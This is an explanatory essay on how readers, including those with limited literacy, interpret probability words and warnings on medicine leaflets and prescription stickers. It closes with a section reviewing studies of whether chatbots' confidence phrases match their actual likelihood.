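All but one of those 38 Russian speakers had been to university. The other samples were students, accountants, online volunteers and people in city parks who were willing to fill in a booklet. People with little schooling are also scarce in newer climate research. In the first two experiments of *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich et al., 2025), about 1% of the participants had less than a high-school education. The nationally representative American sample from 2012 should have included more weak readers, but people who couldn't get through eight IPCC sentences were unlikely to be counted.

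Outside the 24-country survey, these studies also tested few languages, with speakers of only Arabic, English, French, German, Mandarin, Polish and Russian. The survey's translators worked in countries such as Brazil, Japan, Poland and Turkey, whose main languages all have large amounts of published text. Low-resource languages, which have little written or digital material, are nearly absent from this research. Their speakers often must read official documents in a second language such as French or English, sometimes after only a few years of school. The closest evidence about these readers comes from studies of German accountants and Polish students.

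## Side-effect words on European medicine leaflets and the alternatives to them

In its 1998 guideline on medicine leaflets, the European Commission tried to standardise how side effects are described by giving five words fixed meanings, as ICD 203 does for words in American intelligence reports. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reproduced the percentage range assigned to each word. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled the percentages that people without medical training gave for the same words in health studies, most of them British or American.

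| Word | Official meaning | Average lay reading |
|---|---|---|
| very common | 10% or more | 60% |
| common | 1% to just under 10% | 59% |
| uncommon | 0.1% to just under 1% | 18% |
| rare | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | 10% |
| very rare | under 0.01% | too few studies to average |

Readers estimate the frequency of a "rare" side effect at 100 times the top of the official range and 1,000 times the bottom. Their estimates for "very common" most often fall within the official range, but only because that range has no upper limit. In two studies with 1,053 participants, about 70% of estimates fell outside the official range, and people were wrong more often about rarer side effects.

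Readers also hardly distinguish "common" from "very common". *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,003 adults in England. When the side effects were mild, 84% correctly thought that "very common" ones affect more than one person in ten, and 81% wrongly thought the same of "common" ones. Dutch breast cancer patients in *Cocreation with Dutch patients of decision‐relevant information to support shared decision‐making* objected to similar labels because they wouldn't call something "often" at the frequencies the leaflets use. Regulators probably compare a side effect with other side effects, and by that standard 5% is a lot, while patients are more likely to compare it with ordinary life, where common things happen to most people.

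How much the word "common" misleads readers depends on the true risk. *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events* describes an experiment in which 939 American adults read about COVID-19 vaccine side effects in words or in numbers. People who read that fever was "common" put the risk at 41% on average, while people who saw the number put it at 15%. For headache the averages were 45% and 41%, and for fatigue 50% and 45%. Readers' estimates for "common" were similar across the three side effects, which made them roughly right for headache and fatigue but far too high for fever.

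As with the intelligence phrases, some of the error may come from asking people for percentages. Nearly everyone in the English survey understood that "rare" means unlikely. According to a second report on the survey, only 6% thought "rare" side effects were likely or very likely, compared with 45% for "common" ones.

This also weakens Andreadis and colleagues' conclusion that patients may not see a common side effect as more likely than a rare one. They base it on the range of individual estimates, which ran from 0% to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common". But those extremes can come from different people, and someone who puts "rare" at 80% might well put "common" at 95%.

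### What the misreading does to a decision

Suppose a doctor offers a patient a medicine that would cut her chance of a heart attack in the next ten years from 10% to 7%. The leaflet lists headache as "common" and serious muscle damage as "rare". Among 1,000 women like her, the medicine would prevent 30 heart attacks. By the official definitions, it would give 10 to 100 of them headaches and fewer than one serious muscle damage.

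If she reads the words as the average person does, she will expect 590 women to get headaches and 100 to get muscle damage. She decides that preventing 30 heart attacks doesn't justify 100 cases of muscle damage, so she turns the medicine down. Her reasoning is fine, but her estimate of the harm is wrong, and her doctor may never find out if she says only "I'd rather not".

How often this happens is much less clear. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues reviewed, people who saw numbers said they were more likely to take the medicine than people who saw words. On a six-point scale, the difference was 1.45 points for "very common" side effects, 0.90 for "common" ones and 0.39 for "rare" ones (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.76). People overestimate "rare" by a far larger factor than "common", yet the word seems to change their stated choices less. That would make sense if many people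 who put the risk of a "rare" side effect at 10% still feel that it probably won't happen to them.

Almost all the participants were also imagining that they needed the medicine. None of the trials checked whether people took their tablets at home, and Yang and colleagues found very little evidence about medicine-taking in the later research either.

### Numbers instead of words, or beside them

Büchter and colleagues found ten randomised trials, all from two British research groups. Participants read short leaflets that differed only in whether they gave side-effect frequencies in words or numbers. Those who read the words gave higher estimates, by 32 percentage points for "very common", 35 for "common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare". They also rated the side effects as more likely on a six-point scale that didn't use percentages, so trouble with percentages can't be the whole explanation.

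One of these trials tested 120 patients on statins, which lower cholesterol. According to Yang and colleagues, patients who read "common" estimated the risk of a side effect at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. The participants were heart patients from rehabilitation clinics, so the result is more convincing than one from volunteers imagining an illness. A weakness is that the researchers didn't conceal which leaflet the next patient would get, though Büchter and colleagues doubt that this affected the answers.

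Even among people who saw a number, only 9% to 50% gave the correct figure afterwards in the trials that reported this. The statin patients' average estimate of 2.1% is still more than 20 times the official maximum for "rare". A few very high answers could account for much of that. If 98 people answer 0.1% and two answer 90%, the average is 1.9%. Büchter and colleagues suggest that weak number skills may contribute, and that some people may think their own risk is above average.

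Choosing a better word probably wouldn't solve the problem, because English may have no everyday word that makes people think of one in 5,000. In a study that Büchter and colleagues cite, general-practice patients gave their lowest estimates for "rarely" (7.5%) and "almost never" (9.9%).

The Commission's 2009 guideline combines words with numbers, and a typical leaflet now has a heading such as "Common: may affect up to 1 in 10 people". However, an audit of 100 leaflets found the recommended format in only 66% of frequently dispensed products. Adding the number helps. In a 2020 trial, people who read only "common" put the risk at 67.5% on average, while people who read "common, 10 out of 100" put it at 33.6%, still more than three times the stated figure. The second group's answers also varied more (a standard deviation of 30 points, against 20 for the word alone), perhaps because some people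 copied the number and others relied on the word.

Numbers alone seem to work even better. In a trial with 339 people that Yang and colleagues describe, adding the European words to the numbers raised estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, and four of the increases were statistically significant. Wintle and colleagues' experiment on intelligence phrases couldn't have shown this, because no group saw numbers without words.

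The order of the word and the number may matter too. Hart and colleagues describe an experiment that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". Readers gave most weight to whichever part came first. European leaflets usually put the word first, and putting the number first would be an easy change to test.

Another drawback of "up to 1 in 10" is that it gives only an upper limit. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people found the right information more easily with an exact rate than with "up to a 1 in 10 chance". The article is part of Making Numbers Meaningful, a series of systematic reviews on how to present health numbers to the public.

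The article also reports a large study in which people remembered a cancer risk best as a whole number, and worse with each extra digit after the decimal point, which counts against printing the official 0.01%. Calculations were easier when all the rates had the same denominator. So "500 in 10,000" for headache and "5 in 10,000" for muscle damage may be easier to work with than "1 in 20" and "1 in 2,000". They may not be easier for the clinic patients who took Kandula and colleagues' quiz, since only a third of them could work out how many people in 10,000 a risk of .0005 stands for.

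Accurate numbers can also frighten people. In 1995, British doctors and the public learned from warning letters and news reports that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking them, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. The absolute increase was 0.014 percentage points, or about one extra woman in 7,000. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025), another review in the series, confirms that relative figures such as "cuts the risk in half" influence people more than absolute ones such as "reduces risk by 2%".

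Another option is to describe the people who stay well. Yang and colleagues report a trial in which everyone got a placebo. With the usual negative wording about side effects, 54.5% of participants blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% with positive wording. The wording apparently affected what people felt or noticed, not just the numbers they gave.

### Readers with limited health literacy

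Very little of this research can show whether people with limited literacy differ from other people. Andreadis and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions about education, literacy or numeracy because many of the studies gave too little detail about their participants. Education was the best documented of the three, but nine of the 33 studies didn't report it.

The problem may be worse for weak readers. *Consistency and clarity of pharmacogenomic guidance in UK medicine patient information leaflets* reports an average reading age of about 17 for the leaflets' warning sections, compared with 9 to 11 for the UK population. Readability scores have limits, but with text that difficult, some people may stop reading before they reach the word "rare". In the United States, Yang and colleagues reported that 449 patients averaged 53% on questions about official medication guides, and that those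 with low literacy scored about 24 points lower than the rest. The questions covered the guides as a whole, so the difference doesn't show how anyone understood a particular probability phrase.

A 2023 review gathered 28 studies on explaining risks to people with limited health literacy. The reviewers advised against using words alone and found that most of the studies recommended icon arrays (grids with some of the squares or figures coloured in). They called the evidence limited, and most of the experiments were about pictures. The advice against using words alone may be right, but it has been tested directly far less often for these readers than for the general public.

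People who write for readers with limited health literacy have sometimes described risks in words rather than numbers. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* (Richter, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) examined 198 Dutch decision aids, which are leaflets or web pages that set out a patient's options. Of these, 160 gave numerical probabilities and 92 used icon arrays, but only 31 kept to short, simple sentences. Just four stated that people with limited health literacy had helped to develop them, and those four contained no risk numbers. Where they mentioned a risk, they used phrases such as "very rarely", which the knee arthritis aid used for infection problems.

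People with limited health literacy may not want numbers, but the designers may also have cut the numbers along with other material to shorten the longer versions. Richter and colleagues examined documents rather than readers, and nobody had yet evaluated the four aids with the patients they were meant for.

van Strien-Knippenberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2024), in *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, did test readers. In two online experiments, women without breast cancer imagined choosing between no further treatment, hormone therapy, and hormone therapy with chemotherapy. The researchers measured health literacy by asking how often the women needed help with hospital materials, how confident they were with medical forms, and how often written information gave them trouble. Each answer scored 0 to 4, and a score of 2 or less on any question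 counted as lower health literacy. This is a self-rating, so a woman who misreads leaflets without realising it would count as a good reader. The researchers had considered the Newest Vital Sign, but women in the pilot study disliked it and thought it resembled a maths test.

In the first experiment, 219 women saw survival rates as a block of text with numbers, a bar graph or an icon array. In each group, 82% to 84% correctly answered all three questions about the main point, such as which option keeps the most women alive after ten years. The format made no significant difference, but women with higher health literacy had 2.66 times the odds of a better score (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 5.55). On questions about exact numbers, neither format nor health literacy had a significant effect.

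In the second experiment, 282 other women received a list of side effects that showed probabilities as numbers, in a chart, or not at all. Some of the lists also described the side effects. Neither format nor health literacy significantly affected comprehension. But among women who saw the chart without descriptions, those with lower health literacy felt better informed than those with higher health literacy (4.4 against 3.9 out of 5). Their comprehension results don't suggest they understood more, so asking people whether a leaflet was clear is a poor way to test it.

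Neither experiment used words like "rare", so they don't show whether numbers work better than words for these women. In a result relevant to the simplified decision aids, women who got a bare list of side effects rated the risk of hormone therapy at 7.3 out of 10, while those who saw the chart without descriptions rated it at 6.4. Leaving out the probabilities seems to have made the treatment look riskier.

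### Icon arrays and how people misread them

An icon array usually shows 100 small human figures. If a side effect occurs in five people in 100, five figures have a different colour, so the reader can see both the people affected and those unaffected in one picture. *Beyond Fracture Probability* recommends icon arrays for people with low health literacy and cites evidence that they help even people with very weak number skills.

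Icon arrays are of little use for side effects described as "rare", which affect between one person in 10,000 and just under one in 1,000. Even at the top of that range, an array of 100 figures would have none to colour. At the bottom, an array would need 10,000 figures to have one coloured.

An array is a kind of graph, and some people read graphs badly. IPDAS, an international group that sets standards for decision aids, notes that visual aids can be especially helpful for people who struggle with numbers and for people who read graphs well, but many patients will struggle with both numbers and graphs.

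The legend explaining a chart's colours is a common obstacle. The Dutch patients who helped design the charts for van Strien-Knippenberg and colleagues found some legends hard to interpret. The survival array was harder than a simple picture of side effects because it had to show several outcomes. In the researchers' scenario, 72 of 100 women survived without further treatment, and hormone therapy saved about four more. A reader who skips the legend and sees four figures in a different colour might think that only four women survive, or that the treatment harms four.

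Designers can also mislead readers by leaving out the figures of unaffected people. According to *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a picture of five sick people gets a stronger reaction than one that also shows the other 95. Some designers scatter the coloured figures among the others to show that chance decides who is affected, but scattered figures are harder to count than figures in a block.

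Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, found 24 studies of animated or interactive graphics but no strong evidence that they work better than still ones. In a trial with patients who had low health literacy, animation didn't improve answers to knowledge questions. In another study, people did worse with moving arrays and preferred still ones. A simpler change, using human figures instead of plain blocks, does seem to help people remember the risk.

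The Dutch women did no better with an icon array than with text, which seems to conflict with the enthusiasm for these pictures. One explanation is that the text was unusually good, with each option in its own block, the numbers clearly visible and no legend. An icon array may still be much better than a dense paragraph, even if it is no better than a tidy list. Another explanation is that most women understood the main point whichever format they saw, which left little room for a picture to help.

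### A study in which words did better

One study on breast screening, however, found an advantage for words over numbers. Vahabi (2010), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, randomly gave 180 women one of two versions of a brochure about breast cancer and mammograms, with the probabilities in either words or numbers. Nearly two-thirds of the women preferred numbers, but those who got words understood the brochure significantly better. This was true even of women who would have preferred numbers and of women with relatively limited education.

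Vahabi's result matters because it comes from women with limited schooling, while many of the studies that favour numbers tested students or online panel members. It also shows that people's preferences are a poor guide to what they will understand. This weakens the argument that leaflets should use numbers because people prefer them. Andreadis and colleagues found that in 10 of 12 samples, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words.

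These findings call for caution because the women were a convenience sample and Andreadis and colleagues rated the study as having a high risk of bias, a rating they gave to only two of their 33 studies. Also, none of the study's four questionnaires tested reading or number skills, and schooling is a rough substitute for both, as it was in the study of the intelligence phrases.

Vahabi and the researchers who favour numbers could all be right if they meant different things by "understanding". Ancker and colleagues distinguish between several tasks that studies often treat as the same. One leaflet might describe headache as "common" and muscle damage as "rare", while another might give the risks as 5 in 100 and 5 in 10,000.

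| Question | Reader of the words | Reader of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| What is the chance of a headache? | has to guess a number | can copy "5 in 100" |
| Which is more likely, headache or muscle damage? | can see that "common" is more than "rare" | has to compare 100 with 10,000 |
| Is muscle damage rare? | can copy the word | has to know what counts as rare |
| Out of 2,000 patients, how many get a headache? | can't work it out | has to calculate |

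Most of the evidence against the European words comes from the first question. People given numbers can read the answer or recall it from a moment earlier, while people given words have to guess. If Vahabi's questionnaire mostly contained questions like the second and third, the women who read words would have had the same kind of advantage, and could have scored full marks while believing that "rare" means 10%.

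There is too little research to show which format works better for which task. Of the 218 findings that Ancker and colleagues collected, only six compare words with numbers. Three of those concern finding or remembering a figure, and one each concerns comparing risks, putting a risk in a category and calculating. Researchers who write a comprehension questionnaire, or run the user tests required for European leaflets, therefore affect the result through their choice of questions.

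The woman deciding about the heart medicine has to weigh muscle damage against heart attacks, and the table doesn't give her enough information to do that. Knowing that muscle damage is "rare" helps only if the leaflet also states how often the medicine prevents a heart attack. With numbers, she could compare 30 women helped with fewer than one harmed. If she can't manage the numbers, she might do better with a plain sentence saying that the medicine spares far more women a heart attack than it harms.

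## Warning stickers on American prescription bottles

American pharmacies often put coloured stickers on prescription bottles, with messages such as "Take with food" or "For external use only". Unlike the word "rare" on a European leaflet, these messages don't require readers to estimate a probability. Researchers have tested them directly on people with limited literacy, but have seldom done so with probability phrases.

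Davis, Wolf and colleagues (2006), in *Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels*, interviewed 251 patients at a public hospital clinic in Shreveport, Louisiana. The patients looked at eight common stickers, in colour and at actual size, and explained in their own words what each meant. They then took REALM, the test in which people read 66 health words aloud. The table groups the patients by the school grade their score corresponds to and shows the share of each group who explained each sticker correctly.

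| Sticker | 6th grade or below (74 people) | 7th–8th grade (78) | 9th grade or above (99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take with food | 78% | 86% | 86% |
| Do not chew or crush, swallow whole | 46% | 85% | 78% |
| Do not drink alcoholic beverages when taking this medication | 42% | 65% | 60% |
| Medication should be taken with plenty of water | 37% | 73% | 66% |
| For external use only | 8% | 64% | 78% |
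| Refrigerate, shake well, discard after (date) | 8% | 18% | 22% |
| You should avoid prolonged or excessive exposure to direct and/or artificial sunlight … | 4% | 36% | 35% |
| Do not take dairy products, antacids, or iron preparations within 1 hour … | 0% | 6% | 14% |

After adjusting for age, sex and other differences, the odds of misreading a sticker were 3.4 times as high among the weakest readers as among the strongest (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.9). The middle group did about as well as the strongest overall, and scored higher on four of the eight stickers. Misreading therefore seems concentrated among people who read at a sixth-grade level or below, rather than rising steadily as reading level falls.

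Understanding varied widely even among those 74 people. Wolf, Davis and colleagues (2006) reported in *Misunderstanding of prescription drug warning labels among patients with low literacy* that 18% of the 28 who read at third-grade level or below understood the "swallow whole" sticker, compared with 65% of the 46 who read at fourth- to sixth-grade level. Among the weakest readers, 39% did not understand even "Take with food."

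Patients got credit only if their answer covered every part of the message. A patient who explained the "Refrigerate" sticker as "keep medicine chilled" got no credit, even though that patient would have put the bottle in the fridge. This strict scoring is probably one reason only 22% of the best readers got credit for that sticker.

A Canadian study shows how much the method matters. Hwang, Tram and Knarr (2005), in *The effect of illustrations on patient comprehension of medication instruction labels*, asked 130 family-practice patients in Toronto how they would take a medicine with a given sticker on it. All 130 correctly explained the stickers about food, water and alcohol, including the six who read at sixth-grade level or below. The researchers treated each of these stickers as having a single point, so "take it with water" probably counted as correct. The Shreveport percentages may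 therefore overstate how many people would make a harmful mistake. The gap between reading groups in Shreveport is harder to dismiss, because the same scoring rules applied to everyone, and the second rater and the expert panel didn't know how well each patient read.

### What people misread

"For external use only" has a reading level below first grade, according to a formula based on sentence length and how common the words are, but only 8% of the weakest readers understood it. Some took it to mean "use extreme caution in how you take it" or "for adults not kids". Wolf and colleagues think these readers recognised the first few letters of "external" and guessed the rest. The sticker also gives no instruction, so someone who can't read "external" is left with "for use only".

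Some readers of the sunlight sticker thought the sun was a danger to the medicine rather than to themselves, and answered "don't leave medicine in the sun". That is sensible advice for many medicines, which may have made the mistake easier to make, but someone who protects only the medicine could still get a bad sunburn.

The most worrying mistakes reversed the instruction. Some patients read "Do not chew or crush, swallow whole" as "do not swallow whole" or "chew it up so it will dissolve". Chewing some long-acting blood pressure tablets intensifies the dose and could make a patient's blood pressure drop suddenly. The wording probably contributes to these mistakes, because readers may apply "do not" to "swallow whole" as well.

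Readers in every group did worst on stickers with several instructions. To follow the dairy sticker, a patient has to know which foods count as dairy products, recognise antacids and iron preparations, and avoid taking any of them within an hour of the tablet. None of the 74 weakest readers explained it fully, and one answer was "if allergic to dairy, don't take medicine". Davis and colleagues found that the odds of an error were 12.9 times as high for the two hardest texts as for the two easiest. But they also classed the two hardest, about dairy and sunlight, as having several steps, so the study can't separate the effect of hard words from the effect of too many instructions.

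The pictures didn't make up for the unclear wording. Patients thought the symbol on "For external use only" meant "radioactive" or "chills or shaking", and one person saw "someone swallowed a nickel" in the picture about swallowing tablets whole. The picture on the "Refrigerate" sticker showed only a refrigerator, with nothing about shaking or the expiry date. Colours also misled people. Of the 74 patients, 31 used them to judge how serious a message was, taking red to mean danger, yellow caution, and blue, green or white a recommendation. Wolf and colleagues recommended adopting a similar code because patients were already applying one that the manufacturers hadn't intended.

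### Plain words and new pictures

Several researchers then tried to write better stickers. Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a review of 28 studies, describe how Webb and others asked 85 adults in 2008 to interpret common stickers and suggest improvements. REALM showed that 56% of them had limited health literacy. Their comments led to these changes:

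| Original | Replacement |
|---|---|
| external | on your skin |
| prolonged or excessive exposure | limit your time in the sun |
| non-prescription | over-the-counter |

Some replacements are longer than the original wording. "On your skin" has more words than "external", but it names a place that everyone knows. "Over-the-counter" may work less well for people who learned English as adults, because they could know all three words and still not understand the phrase.

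Plain wording can also be too vague. In another study in the review, 21 patients who commented on redesigned stickers wanted to know how much water makes "a full glass", how long they had to follow the warning, and why. Answering these questions on the sticker would help careful readers but bring back the long stickers that weak readers couldn't manage.

Webb's study collected opinions and misreadings, so it couldn't show whether the new wording worked. *Improving Prescription Drug Warnings to Promote Patient Comprehension* (Wolf, Davis and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 500 patients at clinics in Chicago and Shreveport. One group saw nine standard stickers, another saw the same warnings in plain words, and a third saw the plain words with new pictures developed with patients' feedback.

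| Version | Correct explanations | Odds of a correct answer, compared with standard stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.3% | – |
| Plain words | 90.6% | 2.64 (2.00 to 3.49) |
| Plain words and new pictures | 92.1% | 3.26 (2.46 to 4.32) |

Plain words alone cut the error rate roughly in half, from about 20% to 9%. But readers understood the standard stickers far better here than in the earlier Shreveport study, where the average across the eight stickers was about 47%. The trial used different warnings and had a smaller share of weak readers (20% read below seventh-grade level, against 29%). New wording could help more with the hardest of the old stickers, or it might fail there because the instruction itself is complicated.

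The new pictures made no significant difference in the sample as a whole. But among patients with low literacy, the odds of a correct answer were 3.22 times as high with plain words and pictures as with plain words alone (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 7.50). Among patients with marginal literacy, they were 2.59 times as high. So the pictures can't have helped strong readers much, and they probably narrowed the gap between strong and weak readers. They didn't close it, since low literacy still predicted errors in the trial as a whole.

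The effect of plain wording alone on the gap is less clear, because the trial's main results for it combine all reading levels. If plain wording multiplied everyone's odds of a correct answer by 2.64, weak readers who started at 70% correct would rise to 86%, and strong readers who started at 85% would rise to 94%. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 8 only because the strong readers had less room to improve.

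Other trials in Maghroudi and colleagues' review had mixed results on who benefits most. In a test of instructions for when to take tablets, 66% of people with limited health literacy understood the standard version and 91% understood one that named times of day, while the average gain across all participants was small. In a trial with 76 hospital patients, those with limited health literacy benefited no more than the others. When 132 pregnant or breastfeeding women read a warning about harm to unborn babies, 76% understood the standard version, 79% the plain one and 94% the plain one with a picture. Literacy made no significant difference to the benefit, but only 18% of the women had low literacy.

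In the Toronto study, one of the harder stickers warned about drowsiness, alcohol and driving, and 34% of patients explained all three points whether or not they saw a picture. With the picture, six people improved and 11 got worse, mostly because they described what it showed and forgot the rest. The choice of pictures and patients may explain why this result differs from the good results for pictures. The Toronto study tested pictures that pharmacies already used, and almost all its patients read well. The American trial used pictures redesigned with patients, and those who benefited were people who had trouble with the words.

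### Stickers nobody looks at

The interviewers in all of these studies asked people to look at the stickers, but at home a patient may read only the main label before taking the tablet. In *Quantifying Age-Related Differences in Information Processing Behaviors When Viewing Prescription Drug Labels*, Sundar, Becker and colleagues (2012) gave 32 people five bottles each and tracked their eye movements. Almost everyone looked at the white pharmacy label. The estimated chance of looking at the sticker was 92% for adults in their twenties and 54% for those over 50, and the sticker's colour made no difference.

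The older group seemed to remember the stickers less well mainly because they hadn't looked at them. But in the memory test, people had to choose between stickers with the same text in different colours, so it doesn't show whether they remembered the warning. Only five participants scored poorly on a short version of REALM, too few to show whether weak readers look at stickers less often than others.

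By a rough calculation, an older patient who looks at a sticker 54% of the time and understands 80% of the stickers they look at gets the message 43% of the time. If plain wording raised understanding to 91%, the patient would get the message 49% of the time. With the old wording, the figure would be 74% if the patient looked as often as a young adult does. The figures for looking and understanding come from different people and settings, so the exact results mean little, but better wording can't help much while older patients miss the sticker nearly half the time.

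Pharmacies haven't made the stickers easy to find. *Prescription Drug Labeling Medication Errors* (Jeetu and Girish, 2010) describes a check of 85 American bottle labels. The pharmacy's name averaged 13.6-point type, while the stickers averaged 6.5-point. Some bottles had no sticker at all, and the warnings for the same medicine varied by pharmacy. In Northwestern University's *Researchers Simplify Prescription Bottle Warnings* (2010), Wolf argued for printing only the most important warnings because each extra one distracts patients from the rest. This is plausible, but the trial measured how well people understood warnings, so it supports the claim about distraction only indirectly.

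### Other countries and languages

People in South Korea also report paying less attention to warnings than to dosage. For *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2022) surveyed 375 adults in and around Seoul, 71% of whom had a college-level education. Participants rated how thoroughly they read the labels of non-prescription medicines, giving themselves 84 out of 100 for the uses and dosage but only 54 for the cautions and warnings. Those with inadequate health literacy (a score below 61 on a Korean version of REALM) said they read less of the label overall.

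Participants said they didn't know 20% of the words that appear most often on these labels, and people with inadequate health literacy reported about 18 percentage points more unknown words than the others. That gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the health literacy test and the label test measure nearly the same thing. The health literacy test, the Korean REALM, asks people whether they know each of 66 medical words, and the label test asked the same about 100 more. The groups differed much less on multiple-choice questions about prescription instructions, which had right and wrong answers. In another multiple-choice test, 99% understood a picture meaning "do not take if pregnant", but 49% misunderstood the one for "may cause bleeding".

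Less evidence comes from poorer countries, and little of it concerns warnings. Maghroudi and colleagues found that, of 204 outpatients in a semi-urban part of Cameroon, 88% understood dosing instructions written out in full, 90% understood symbols and 27% understood Latin abbreviations. The researchers didn't report health literacy. For *Patients’ Insight of Interpreting Prescriptions and Drug Labels* (2013), Patel, Khan and colleagues interviewed 181 adults at a well-equipped hospital in Karachi, Pakistan. Even among the 137 with university degrees, only 23% said they always understood the precautions for their medicines. Of the 16 with no schooling, all women, six used the label to identify their medicines, and rewording a sticker would probably make no difference to the other ten.

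Locally made pictures may reach more of these people. Dowse, Okeyo and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical indication pictograms for low literacy viewers*, tested ten pictures showing side effects and what medicines are for. They tested them in Makhanda, South Africa, on 90 isiXhosa speakers with limited English and at most 12 years of schooling, who understood 7.9 of the ten on average. That is encouraging for warnings about a symptom, but an instruction with an "if" or a time limit is much harder to draw.

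Immigrants often have to rely on labels in a language they read poorly. Maghroudi and colleagues describe a multiple-choice survey of 691 first-generation immigrants in the Netherlands and 153 Dutch pharmacy students, in which fewer than 8% of participants correctly interpreted "Avoid sunlight exposure". Random guessing would usually produce more correct answers than that, so many participants probably shared the same misreading.

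Labels in the patient's own language seem to help. In a randomised experiment from 2012, also in the review, 202 adults with limited English, who spoke five other languages between them, used a tray to show when they would take a medicine. Those given translated instructions in plain words, with set times of day, were 25% more likely to show the correct times than those given standard instructions (95% confidence interval 6% to 48%). The new labels changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much translation contributed. The experiment also didn't report health literacy, so we don't know whether people who read poorly in their own language benefited.

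### From understanding to taking the medicine

None of these sticker studies checked what people did at home, and someone who can explain an instruction may not be able to apply it. In a separate study of dosing labels by Davis, Wolf and others, summarised by Maghroudi and colleagues, 71% of patients with low literacy could explain "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". Only 35% could say how many tablets that makes in a day, compared with 80% of the strongest readers. Working out the daily total takes numeracy as well as reading. In MDedge's *Low literacy limits label comprehension*, the physician Dean Schillinger raised another problem, that the researchers hadn't accounted for poor eyesight or cognitive problems.

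One experiment from the same review tested behaviour more directly by asking 87 adults to put beads in a tray to show how they would take a painkiller over a day. With a standard label, 32% went over the limit of six pills in 24 hours. With a label that set out the instructions under "Take", "Wait" and "Stop", 14% did. But the new label didn't stop people from spacing doses too closely, and most participants read well.

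The best evidence on what patients did comes from a 2016 trial by Wolf and others, which again tested dosing instructions rather than warnings. It followed 845 people with diabetes or high blood pressure for nine months, 37% of whom had limited health literacy. The new labels combined plain instructions and set times of day with larger print and a better layout. By the end, 86% of patients with the new labels knew how to take their medicines properly, compared with 77% of those with standard labels, and people with limited literacy benefited most. The improvement was clear for English speakers but uncertain for Spanish speakers. However, patients with the new labels were no better at taking their medicines, as measured by pill counts and their own reports of missed doses.

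## Whether chatbots choose confidence phrases that fit

A company writing a medicine leaflet can take the frequency of a side effect from its trials and look up the matching word in a table. A chatbot usually has neither the frequency nor the table. It generates "probably" the same way it generates the rest of the answer, and if the word doesn't match the actual likelihood, it will mislead even readers who understand it perfectly.

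To check the fit, researchers compare how often the model is right, how confident it is internally, and which phrase it prints. They can measure accuracy with questions whose answers are known, but they have to estimate internal confidence, often by asking the same question many times. If a model attributes someone's heartburn to ibuprofen in 12 of 20 answers, its estimated confidence in that cause is 60%. "Probably" would fit that estimate, while "definitely" would overstate it.

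Researchers call a phrase faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence. A faithful phrase can still be badly calibrated. If a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20, its internal confidence is 100%, so "definitely" would be faithful but would mislead the reader.

Most of this research tests models, and people only supply reference percentages or judge some of the answers. It can show whether readers should trust a phrase, but it provides almost no evidence about how someone with limited literacy would understand it.

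### Turning a known number into words

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, made the task easier by giving nine models the numbers. Each prompt presented 100 estimates of one risk, such as the chance of a catastrophic flood next year, as another AI system's output. The model had to choose one of the climate panel's seven likelihood phrases to match how high the estimates were, and one of seven uncertainty phrases, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain", to match how closely they agreed. The researchers used 100 sets of estimates in six settings, including cancer and restaurant tips, and repeated each prompt ten times at each of ten levels of randomness.

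| Model | Calibration score, likelihood | Calibration score, uncertainty | Consistency, likelihood | Consistency, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
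| Olmo3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

Consistency is how often a model chose the same phrase when given the same prompt again. Most models were consistent, but some, like Gemma3, consistently chose phrases that didn't match the numbers. Six of the nine were small open models, so the averages are weak evidence about the large chatbots most people use.

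The calibration score is narrower than its name suggests. It compares every pair of predictions that got different phrases. A pair earns one point if the stronger phrase went with the higher number, half a point if the numbers were equal, and nothing if the order was reversed. The researchers then applied a penalty for unused phrases:

score = (points ÷ number of pairs) × (log of phrases used ÷ log of phrases available)

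Only the order of the phrases matters, so a model could get a perfect score like this:

| Actual chance | Phrase the model chooses | What the climate panel means by it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | exceptionally unlikely | less than 1% |
| 15% | very unlikely | less than 10% |
| 25% | unlikely | less than 33% |
| 35% | about as likely as not | 33–66% |
| 45% | likely | more than 66% |
| 55% | very likely | more than 90% |
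| 65% to 95% | virtually certain | more than 99% |

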